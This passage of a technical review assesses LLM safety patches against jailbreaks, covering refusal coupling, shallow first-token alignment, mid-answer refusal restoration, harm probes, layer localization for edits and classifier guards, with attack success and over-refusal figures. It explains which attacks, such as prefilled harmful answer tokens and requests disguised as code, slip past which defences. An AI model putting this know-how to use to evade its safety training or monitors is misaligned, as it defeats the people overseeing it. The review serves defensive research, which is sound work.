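Coupling has the best balance in both models, but some of the other methods probably performed below their best. The team had to reimplement representation bending, and their version refused nearly everything, whereas Yousefpour and colleagues, who designed the method, found that it barely raised over-refusal in Llama-3-8B. The team also could not get rerouting to work well on Qwen, even after training for longer and trying other layers. Rerouting did work on Llama, where it came close to coupling and refused fewer requests on a second over-refusal test, CoCoNot (5.4% against 8.1%).

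Coupling had more side effects in larger models. On Llama-3.1-70B, the harm score fell from 61.8 to 6.4 and average capability held steady, but refusals on CoCoNot rose from 2.0% to 7.4%. On Qwen2.5-72B, the harm score fell from 52.3 to 14.8 and CoCoNot refusals rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

### Coupling or the KL penalty?

*HARC* attributes its low cost to acting only on the harm and refusal directions, which leaves the rest of the residual stream alone. The heavily weighted KL penalty is an obvious alternative explanation. The paper's ablation adds the losses one at a time, so it partly separates the two. The harm scores in this table cover three types of jailbreak and the capability averages four tests. (The "before" averages are recalculated from the paper's individual scores, because its own include a fifth test.)

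| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: harm score | XSTest refusals | Capability | Qwen2.5-7B: harm score | XSTest refusals | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 49.2 | 10.9% | 68.0 | 63.1 | 9.1% | 73.3 |
| Refusal text only | 18.0 | 23.9% | 65.7 | 31.2 | 33.9% | 63.9 |
| Refusal text and KL | 23.3 | 6.5% | 67.5 | 40.0 | 9.6% | 72.7 |
| Refusal text, KL and coupling | 12.0 | 3.5% | 68.4 | 17.3 | 2.6% | 72.6 |

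Adding the KL penalty to refusal training lowered over-refusal by 17 points in Llama and 24 in Qwen, out of total drops of 20 and 31 points. It also restored all but about half a point of the capability each model had lost, but made the models somewhat less robust. Adding coupling then roughly halved the harm scores and lowered over-refusal a little more.

Coupling made the patch more robust, but its limited side effects came mostly from the KL penalty, which doesn't depend on where the model represents harm or refusal. To support the claim about acting only on two directions, the team would need to train a version with coupling and no KL penalty, which they did not do. A version that coupled two random directions would also be a useful control, because the coupling loss itself adds information about which prompts are harmless.

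Robustness was similar whether the coupling applied to the prompt, the answer or both. Llama's harm score was 12.0 with coupling in the prompt alone and 11.3 with coupling in the answer alone. Using both mainly reduced over-refusal.

### Safety in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why a model might register harm during an answer and still continue. Safety training mostly changes how an answer begins, so a model that has got past the opening is hardly safer than one with no safety training.

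Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version of Llama-2-7B had no safety training, but forcing it to start with a stock refusal phrase cut its share of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Text that begins with a refusal seldom goes on to help, and a model learns this pattern from ordinary pretraining. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only its first few words.

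This is fragile because training can make a harmful answer unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of that token times the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.8, so their product is 0.72. If training cuts the first to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to 0.0008, but once the first token is in place, the rest still follows with probability 0.8.

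Qi and colleagues found this pattern in real chat models. On a set of harmful answers, the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model was much larger over the first few tokens than later. They attribute this to training data that lacks answers which start to help and then refuse. People do not write such examples, and a model that always opens with a refusal never produces them. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, add that the training gradient is also concentrated on early tokens, so the safety signal weakens as the answer goes on.

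The remedy is to train on the missing examples. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to refuse at once half the time, and otherwise after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained it on a retain set of harmless instructions paired with its own earlier answers, which protected its ordinary behaviour.

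| Type of attack | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string, two test sets | 36.5%, 65.6% | 18.4%, 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, two test sets | 54.9%, 84.3% | 11.3%, 1.0% |

The training reduced the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested over-refusal in a version of Gemma-2-9B trained in the same way. That version refused 12.8% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 14.0% before the training, and no school mathematics questions. This is another patch on outputs that does little harm to usefulness, and its advantage over ordinary refusal training comes from the examples used in training.

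The protection weakens further into an answer, though. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set. The original model almost never refused, so this is far better, but training on the first 100 tokens evidently did not teach Gemma to stop whenever an answer is harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tackles the same problem by changing the order of training. It compared standard preference optimisation with a staged version in three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, the staged version suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly.

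Qi and colleagues also tested the idea by protecting the opening of the model's answers during later training. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a strong penalty for changing the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. The penalty reduced performance more when the new task was mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% with the penalty and 41.7% without it.

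This is good evidence for surface-bound safety, with refusal depending mainly on how the answer begins.

### Restoring refusal partway through an answer

A model that is surface-bound in this sense can still register harm later in its answer. Zhang and colleagues show that it can also act on that harm if it is given a chance to refuse. At intervals during an answer, their method inserts the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which normally appears only at the start of a reply. The model then writes up to 20 more tokens. If they contain a refusal, the method stops the answer. Otherwise, it discards them and the answer continues.

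With no change to the weights, most of the well-aligned models refused more than 95% of the time, even deep into a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time once an attacker had supplied 100 tokens of the answer. Inserting the marker brought its refusal rate back above 95%, even with 500 tokens supplied.

This changes what "too late" means in *HARC*. If the prompt had irreversibly committed the model to answering, a formatting marker would not help. It seems more likely that safety training tied refusal to the place where replies begin, so harm the model recognises elsewhere cannot easily trigger a refusal. If so, refusal being tied to a surface feature and refusal being disconnected from the model's recognition of harm are the same fault here.

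The team also trained a linear probe on the activations at the inserted marker. It separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy in every model family, and it stopped nearly all harmful answers at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. It reduced the average success rate of several jailbreaks from over 50% to under 3%, with little over-refusal. Probes on the last ordinary token of the answer were less accurate, so the marker may trigger a new assessment of the text rather than reveal an existing one. Zou and colleagues' probes, which read ordinary answer tokens, suggest that some of the signal is present without the marker.

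### Does the model use the signal?

A probe can find information that plays no part in a model's behaviour. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary, so a classifier could separate them well even if refusal never depended on the features it uses. Latent Guard and the other detectors are still useful, but by themselves they cannot show that safety is disconnected. Showing that requires a signal that normally helps cause refusal.

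The steering results answer much of this objection. Zhao and colleagues showed that adding the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse, and that in the other test it changes the model's stated view of the harm. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that a model still did not refuse when the attention heads that carry refusal were disabled and the harm signal was then amplified, at strengths of up to 20. Together these results suggest that the harm signal influences refusal only through particular components. However, the researchers deliberately broke the link between the harm signal and refusal, so the experiment does not show that jailbreaks break it in the same place.

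Safety training also seems to build on a signal that the model already has from pretraining. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* took harmfulness directions from successive checkpoints of OLMo, an open model, and used them to steer the finished chat model. Directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect of the expected kind, and those from any stage of post-training had a much stronger one.

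The most persuasive evidence that models recognise harm they fail to refuse is Zhang and colleagues' inserted marker, which led models that were producing a harmful answer to refuse, with no change to their weights. The marker restored refusal less reliably in a DeepSeek reasoning model, although the probe still detected nearly all the harm. In that model, part of the signal was readable but not enough to cause a refusal.

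*Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* finds that short pieces of text inserted at any point in an answer can change how safe the rest is. It also finds that a model's alignment with its refusal directions does not predict how well it resists these insertions.

A more direct test would be to restore only the refusal signal in persona jailbreaks to its level on the plain request, and see whether the model refuses. The test would also need to apply the same adjustment to harmless persona prompts, to check that the model still answers them. O'Brien and colleagues came close to this when they used modest steering against optimised strings, but they did not match the signal to each request.

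### Jailbreaks that disconnection does not explain

A broken link between recognising harm and refusing can explain a jailbreak only if the model recognises the harm. Llama-3.1-8B apparently doesn't recognise it when another model has rewritten the request, at least until it starts to answer. Restoring the link in the prompt should therefore do little against such an attack, so the fix has to work on the answer or teach the model to recognise the harm in the rewritten request. This may be why O'Brien and colleagues needed very strong steering to stop these attacks. Innocently worded requests with a harmful purpose, like the question about fireworks, are even harder to stop, because even the answer may look harmless.

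Requests disguised as code are the clearest exception. Both signals are low in the prompt and only moderate in the answer, so a coupling loss has little to amplify. Coupling reduced the harm score for this type from 35.0 to 29.0 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 41.7 to 34.0 in Qwen2.5-7B, whereas it brought the scores for some other types close to zero. Fine-tuning on refusals alone raised the scores for code to 45.5 and 50.5. In Llama-3.1-70B, coupling cut the score from 68.8 to 24.2, so a larger model may detect more of the harm in code, although *HARC* did not test that.

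Training on different data helped most in the small Llama model. Preference optimisation on a separate set of safe and unsafe answers lowered the code score to 15.7 by itself, and to 6.0 when applied after coupling. In Qwen, the same combination lowered the code score to 19.0 but also undid much of the protection against the other three types, and the average harm score rose from 13.3 to 26.0.

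## Does locating refusal show where to fix it?

*HARC* applies its coupling loss at selected layers, and other patches train only certain neurons or act along a certain direction. These choices usually rest on the assumption that the part of a model producing a behaviour is also the best part to change. This assumption can be wrong, because every layer adds to the same residual stream.

Suppose a model refuses when the refusal reading in its residual stream is at least 2. On a plain harmful request, layer 8 adds 3 to this reading and layer 15 adds nothing, so ablation shows that refusal depends on layer 8. A jailbreak then cuts layer 8's contribution to zero. Training either layer to add 3 on the jailbreak could restore refusal. The better choice depends on which layer has the information to distinguish the jailbreak from a harmless request, and on what else that layer does, neither of which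 ablation measures.

### Locating facts and editing them

Researchers first tested the assumption on facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the words that name the subject and then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. Adding noise to "The Space Needle", for example, lowers the probability that the model names Seattle from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring certain layers raises the probability again, those layers carry the fact.

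The team then replaced each fact with a false one by changing a single MLP layer, and repeated this at nine layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%, so knowing where a fact was stored barely helped predict where editing it would work.

That comparison left little variation for tracing to explain, since the edits were over 96% successful on average at every layer except the last. But tracing also explained little where success varied more. Across five editing tasks, including erasing and strengthening facts, and four editing methods, it never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to store it, so an edit at another layer can override the stored version. They tested only short factual prompts,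 on models that are small and old by current standards.

A different way of locating facts did help. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When these models recall an athlete's sport, some MLP layers first look up the sport and add it to the activations, and later components turn it into an answer. The team found the lookup layers by training probes to predict the sport and noting where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then trained the models to give a wrong sport, changing only the lookup layers, only the components that causal tracing picked out, only random components, or the whole model. The first three versions had equal numbers of trainable weights.

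The team tested the edits with multiple-choice questions, a format not used in training. The lookup edit produced the new answer more often than any other edit, by a margin of over 40%. It was also harder to undo. When the team retrained the edited models on half of the original facts, models edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the other half, while models with lookup edits recovered only about 20%. The lookup edit's advantage was much smaller when the edit covered every athlete in a sport.

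The two studies agree about causal tracing. Guo and colleagues found that training the components it identified often worked no better than training the whole model. Tracing finds the components that most affect the output, and many of these only format an answer that the model has already looked up. A jailbreak patch would make a similar mistake if it trained the layers that produce the words of a refusal but not the earlier layers that register harm. Such a patch might fail whenever the wording changed. This is only an analogy, since neither study tested refusal.

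Later work on editing facts confirms that location matters, but the best location depends on the goal. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) compared layers chosen by their gradients with three random layers. In GPT-2 XL, the overall editing score was 0.71 for the chosen layers and 0.63 for the random ones. In Gemma 3 12B, the scores were 0.78 and 0.71, but the chosen layers disturbed unrelated facts slightly more than the random ones. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) trained each of 160 locations in Llama-3-8B separately. Edits to early layers carried over best to new wording, while edits to later layers better preserved the model's other abilities.

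### When random locations work as well

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how a successful edit can mislead. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Following earlier work, they trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Steering these heads made the model's answers more truthful. Steering 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect, and the difference between the chosen heads and random ones was far too large to be chance.

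This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model represents truthfulness in the chosen heads, because the steering directions came from the same activations as the probes, so heads with poor probes also received poor edits. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers and a rank-1 LoRA patch restricted to those heads. Random sets now often did as well as the chosen set, and about as well as a patch that could edit every head.

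They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked as well as the unrestricted patch, though none of the five had an accurate probe. The other 19 worked less well, so location still made a difference, but the probes had failed to identify the good locations. A researcher who tried only one random head as a control would have missed these five about four times in five.

### Tests on refusal

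*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) provides evidence that it matters which layers a safety patch changes. Its patch edits selected weights without any training. In three models with 28 to 32 layers, patching only the first 13 to 16 layers kept 95% of the benefit. When patching started from the last layer and moved backwards, 19 to 31 layers were needed to reach the same level. In a Phi model, patching only the first 26 layers gave 123% of the full patch's gain on one benchmark, so patching the remaining layers as well made the result worse.

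The paper's explanation is that an early edit changes the information later layers receive, while a late edit has to reverse a decision the model has already made. But in two of the models, the selected weights cluster in the layers with the largest effects, so the early and late edits may differ in size as well as depth. When Zong and colleagues transplanted blocks of the same size, blocks at quite different depths did about equally well.

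A layer with a very clear signal can still be a poor place for a patch. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered a model that takes images as well as text. Steering at layers 7 to 10 of its vision component changed refusal of unsafe requests from 84% to between 6% and 96%, depending on the strength and sign. Layers 18 to 20 also separated the classes of input clearly, but steering there along the same direction hardly changed refusal. Someone choosing a layer by probe accuracy alone could easily have picked one of these later layers.

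The effects of an edit's size and spread can also be mistaken for an effect of its location. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) compared ordinary steering with steering that uses features from a sparse autoencoder. Feature steering seemed more precise when both methods changed the activations by the same total amount, but it acted at one layer while ordinary steering spread its change over all of them. When both acted at the same layer, ordinary steering was more precise. Ordinary steering also preserved capability better when the aim was to add refusal.

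Several papers report good results from training only the neurons or layers identified as involved in safety. In *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025), training less than 0.1% of a model's neurons improved safety with a negligible effect on usefulness, and training many more worked less well. That comparison varies only the number of neurons, so it does not show that the chosen neurons were better than an equally small set of others. *NeuroBreak* (2025) also trains only the safety neurons it identifies, using stock refusals that begin with phrases such as "I cannot provide guidance on". Training on a fixed opening like this could cause over-refusal no matter which neurons are trained.

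Knowing that a layer matters is also not enough to know how to change it. *SLDR* (2026), a method for restoring safety after harmful fine-tuning, finds that strengthening some layers increases refusal while strengthening others reduces it. The method uses both kinds of layer and applies its patch only under certain conditions.

### Reactivating hidden safety

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, argue that when further training weakens a reasoning model's refusals, it hides the original safety mechanism without removing it. Their patch, SafeReAct, might count as a fix guided by location, but the parts they located were for reasoning, not safety.

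To find them, the team adapted Wei and colleagues' search for safety-only weights. They took the 40% of weights that mattered most on reasoning problems and excluded any that were also in the top 30% on safety examples. Removing the weights selected this way made two DeepSeek-R1 models much safer, while removing a random 20% of weights left their safety unchanged. The random removal is a useful control, but it may have removed a different number of weights, because the procedure could select anywhere from 10% to 40% of them.

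The team did not release the pruned model as the fix. They used it as a target for training a LoRA patch on the full model, with two losses:

align = |h′(harmful request) − h_pruned(harmful request + safety reminder)|  
retain = |h′(reasoning example) − h(reasoning example)|

h′ comes from the model being trained and h from the original, as in representation rerouting, while h_pruned comes from the pruned model. The losses apply at every fifth layer, and their weights change during training as they do in rerouting.

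The table compares SafeReAct with rerouting and SafeChain, which fine-tunes on about 50,000 examples of safe reasoning. It shows the share of JailbreakBench's harmful requests that each model answered harmfully and each model's accuracy on competition mathematics.

| Model | Harmful answers: before | SafeReAct | Rerouting | SafeChain | MATH-500: before | SafeReAct | Rerouting | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
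| R1 Llama 8B | 33% | 0% | 2% | 27% | 81% | 80% | 79% | 66% |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 45% | 1% | 47% | 8% | 83% | 81% | 82% | 70% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43% | 0% | 41% | 9% | 78% | 76% | 73% | 69% |
| R1 Qwen 14B | 23% | 0% | 17% | 7% | 85% | 84% | 82% | 75% |

SafeReAct made all four models much safer and lowered their mathematics scores by one or two points. On a medical model, it cut harmful answers from 66% to 6% and lowered accuracy on medical questions from 77% to 74%. Refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose by at most two points in the four models, although this count includes only responses with stock refusal phrases.

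The patch probably works somewhat less well than these figures suggest. Li and colleagues used JailbreakBench to choose how many weights to prune, then reported results on the same benchmark. They also chose a good value for the overall strength of the losses. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on school mathematics was 91% at the chosen strength and between 86% and 88% at the other three they tried. The harmful requests were plainly worded, so the results do not show how well the patch resists jailbreaks.

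SafeReAct was not compared with an edit of equal size elsewhere in the network, and a patch spread over every fifth layer is hardly local. The comparison with rerouting suggests that location was not the deciding factor. Both patches trained LoRA adapters on the same layers with the same settings but used different training targets and data, and rerouting failed in three of the four models.

It is also unclear how much the pruned model contributed, because the target activations came from prompts that included a safety reminder. Training towards the unpruned model's activations on the same prompts would separate the effect of pruning from that of the reminder. Reminders and example refusals in the prompt also made the unpatched models safer. They cut R1 Qwen 7B's harmful answers from 45% to between 23% and 34%, but lowered its accuracy on school mathematics from 92% to between 81% and 87%.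 These prompts reduced the model's capability more than SafeReAct did, even though they left its weights unchanged.

### Fixes that leave the weights alone

A developer can avoid the question of where to edit a model by putting a classifier around it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly such a guard can adapt to new jailbreaks. They took one successful example from each of six attack families and had a language model write about 1,000 variations per family. They then trained Llama Guard 2, a classifier that screens prompts, on these variations and on ordinary requests.

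This cut attack success by an average of 99.6% across three protected models on the same kinds of attack, and by 93.6% on modified versions of them. Without the variations, average attack success after training was about 12%, compared with 1.3% when the team used the full number. The modified attacks still belonged to the six families, so the test is weaker evidence about completely new types.

The team set the guard's threshold so that the refusal rate on its training data stayed the same. They describe the rise in refusals of other harmless requests as minimal, and show it on a graph without giving an exact figure. Both sets of ordinary requests came from WildChat, which probably made the guard look more precise. Training the guard doesn't increase the compute needed to run it, but the guard has 8 billion parameters, at least as many as two of the three models it protected.

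Anthropic's classifiers show how much over-refusal can vary without any change to the protected model's weights. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes separate classifiers for prompts and answers, trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of testing, no outside attacker got the prototype to answer all ten target questions in reasonable detail. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

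The team then added more categories of harmless content, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. The improved classifiers covered the same range of forbidden topics, refused about 1.74% of traffic and stopped more of the recorded attacks, though the attackers had no chance to adapt to them. The 0.38-point rise in refusals that Anthropic reports for its first system comes from a narrower version that covered only chemical weapons.

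*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computation, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
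| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the last system's refusal rate is 87% lower than the original's, a figure that comes from comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 points from 2025. Compared with the first row of this table, the rate is about a third lower, and adding the probe slightly raised refusals. The evidence that the probe improved robustness is also weak. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and at the previous system's rate we would expect only 1.7 in that many attempts.

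The savings in computation are much clearer. A linear probe reuses activations that the model has already calculated. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and both then contribute to the decision. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports a similar saving from a monitor that adds one layer's worth of computation. The monitor detected harm slightly better than a separate classifier that increased computation by about 25%, although nobody had yet tried to design attacks against the monitor.

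These low costs are weak evidence of where the protected model represents refusal, because a classifier can work in front of a model that has never learned to refuse. On a sample of prompts from the 2025 testing, Sharma and colleagues found that ordinary safety training reduced attack success only from about 16% to 14%, while adding the two classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The classifiers accounted for most of the reduction, and they would have done so wherever the model represented refusal.

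Like Zou and colleagues' harmfulness probes, the probe shows that harm can be read from a model's activations, here in a large commercial model. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, it was almost as good as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two made fairly different mistakes. But it worked better the more layers it read, and attack success was about 1.4% when it read all of them at once. It therefore does not identify one place where the model represents harm, let alone the place where harm leads to refusal.

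### What to measure before choosing a fix

An engineer comparing fixes should measure capability and over-refusal at the same level of robustness, using tests that resemble how people use the product. Overall refusal rates can hide problems for a particular group of users. The 2025 classifiers increased mistaken refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

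Robustness tests should include whole types of attack that were left out of training, not just new prompts. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested steering methods intended to reduce over-refusal. Most of them hardly affected refusal of ordinary harmful requests, and the largest drop was about 10%. But the steered models refused far less often under jailbreaks. A developer who tested only plain requests would have concluded that steering barely weakened the models' safety.

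If the engineer also wants to know whether a patch works because of its location, the test needs control edits at other locations. These should have the same number of trainable weights, use the same data and retain set, and change the activations by a similar amount. Each control needs its own tuning, since Wang and Veitch's random heads looked useless until the edits to them were properly optimised. Several controls are better than one, and some should be at the same depth as the patch, to separate the effect of the chosen neurons from that of the layer.

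Full training runs at many locations may be too expensive, but small trials can narrow the choice. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that measuring where a memory was stored added little to predictions of which edit would work. The model's response to a weak version of the edit predicted this much better, and choosing edits this way did less damage to related memories.

Suppose a patch to four located layers cuts attack success from 40% to 5% and lowers capability by one point. If ten tuned control patches of the same size each lose six to nine points to reach 5%, the location probably explains the smaller loss. If four of the ten also lose only about one point, the patch may still be worth using, but its small capability loss is no evidence that refusal is represented in those layers.
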